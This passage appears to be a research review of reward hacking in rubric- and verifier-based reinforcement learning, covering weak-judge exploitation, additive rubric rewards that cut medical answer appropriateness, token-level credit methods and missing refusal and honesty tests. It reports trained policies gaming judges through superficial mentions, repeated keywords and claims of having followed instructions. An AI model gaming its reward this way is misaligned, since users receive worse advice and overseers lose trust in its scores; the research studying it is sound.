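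Adding a second reward signal doesn't always lower constraint accuracy. In *VerIF*, removing the judge for soft constraints from the reward lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 59.0% on CFBench and from 84.5% to 74.7% on IFEval, even though code can check every constraint in IFEval. The judge may help because it scores requirements from the same prompt, whereas a general preference model can favor responses that violate them.

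### When a judge passes what it should fail

A policy can also raise its reward by exploiting mistakes in the verifier. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and measured what share were rejected by all three frontier models in a reference panel.

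With the weak judge, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weak judge made three kinds of mistake about equally often. It accepted part of a requirement as the whole, inferred a statement that the response never made, or accepted something merely on the same topic. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often.

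The weak judge's reward kept rising after real quality had peaked, so it could not be used to decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues derived a stopping signal from the policy's own log-probabilities, using a calculation much like replay. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, then rescores them without it. The gap between the two log-probabilities shrinks as the policy learns to write such responses without the rubric. In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak.

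### When the rubric itself is incomplete

A better judge did not solve the problem. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it judged without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

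Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the preference for the untrained policy came from the make-up of the rubrics. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded responses for including something, and under 9% rewarded them for being correct or for leaving something out. The team trained each configuration only once, but the preference appeared in all four runs.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal and traced it to how the reward combines the criteria. The experiments trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps on medical questions, using three random seeds. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, the kind of score this training optimises. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

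| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria scored separately and added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| The same, with criteria reweighted | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, judged as one list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups rewritten with conditions for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |

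Adding up the criteria scores gives, in effect, a weighted satisfaction rate. Training on this reward raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. Answers became four times as long after training, but a tighter length limit made them 42% shorter with hardly any improvement. Length alone therefore does not explain the drop in appropriateness. A penalty for moving away from the untrained policy restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

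Edits to the untrained model's answers showed that the additive reward favored superficial mentions over important advice. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy can therefore omit the key recommendation and still gain reward by mentioning something easy. Grouping helps because it applies all-or-nothing reward within each group, so isolated mentions earn almost nothing. Even the best version scored 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness.

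The damage depends on the task. On a smaller set of test prompts, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. These results may only partly apply to user constraints, because a customer who asks for a closing phrase wants it, whereas nobody asked the medical model for most of the items on its checklist.

### Would token-level credit help?

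Suppose a response solves the flower shop problem correctly but leaves out the required word "shoulder". Uniform credit can penalise the algebra along with everything else. With few responses per prompt, these mistaken penalties don't fully cancel, so some of the loss on general benchmarks could come from random drift in unrelated text. MRTPO should reduce this drift because it gives unrelated text less of the advantage.

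The policy wrote the page of repeated keywords because it satisfied the verifier and no constraint required a solution to the problem, not because of drift. A method that only redistributes constraint rewards has no reward to assign to the solution, however precisely it locates the keywords. RTT may even discourage correct solutions, because its token term can slightly penalise correct algebra around the required words.

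Token-level credit could also encourage hollow additions. By design, MRTPO can reward one correct phrase in an otherwise poor response, as it did with response D in the bank example. If a medical answer omits the emergency referral but earns a checklist point for mentioning hydration, uniform credit may penalise the whole answer, while MRTPO could reward the mention. MRTPO adds up separate advantages for each constraint, and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding up separately scored criteria made answers worse. *CriPO* deliberately protects the parts of bad answers that satisfy a criterion, so it should face the same risk.

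A method that learns a required format in a third fewer steps can also be expected to find a loophole in the verifier sooner. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that more efficient optimisation "makes it easier to optimize misspecified rewards". They tested MRTPO only with programs as verifiers, so its behaviour with a fallible judge is unknown.

Token-level credit seems more likely to reduce accidental damage to unrelated text than to prevent damage caused by the reward itself. It may well make matters worse if the verifier or rubric is poor.

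### What the experiments left out

*Rubrics to Tokens* reports no tests of honesty, refusals or open-ended answer quality. It warns that a token-level term that is too strong harms the response as a whole, but the only evidence it gives is constraint scores. Zheng and colleagues' main results for CC-OPD come from seven instruction-following benchmarks, and Zhai and colleagues' main results come from instruction following, database queries and tool calls. Xia and colleagues measure answer quality in their main experiments, but only with rubrics.

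Refusals are worth testing because constraint training could plausibly weaken them. A short refusal fails most constraints on length, keywords and format, while a harmful answer can satisfy them all. If the training data contain harmful requests and the reward includes no safety check, the policy receives less reward for refusing than for complying. Honesty is also a concern because policies have already learned to produce outputs that assure a judge they followed every instruction.

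Researchers already have the tools to compare uniform and token-level credit on these questions. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge to see when a policy starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family, using responses to unfamiliar prompts every 20 steps, to track how much the training judge overrates the policy. To counter this, it leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, while *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training. Training GDPO and MRTPO against the same biased judge would show whether better-placed credit speeds up the exploitation.
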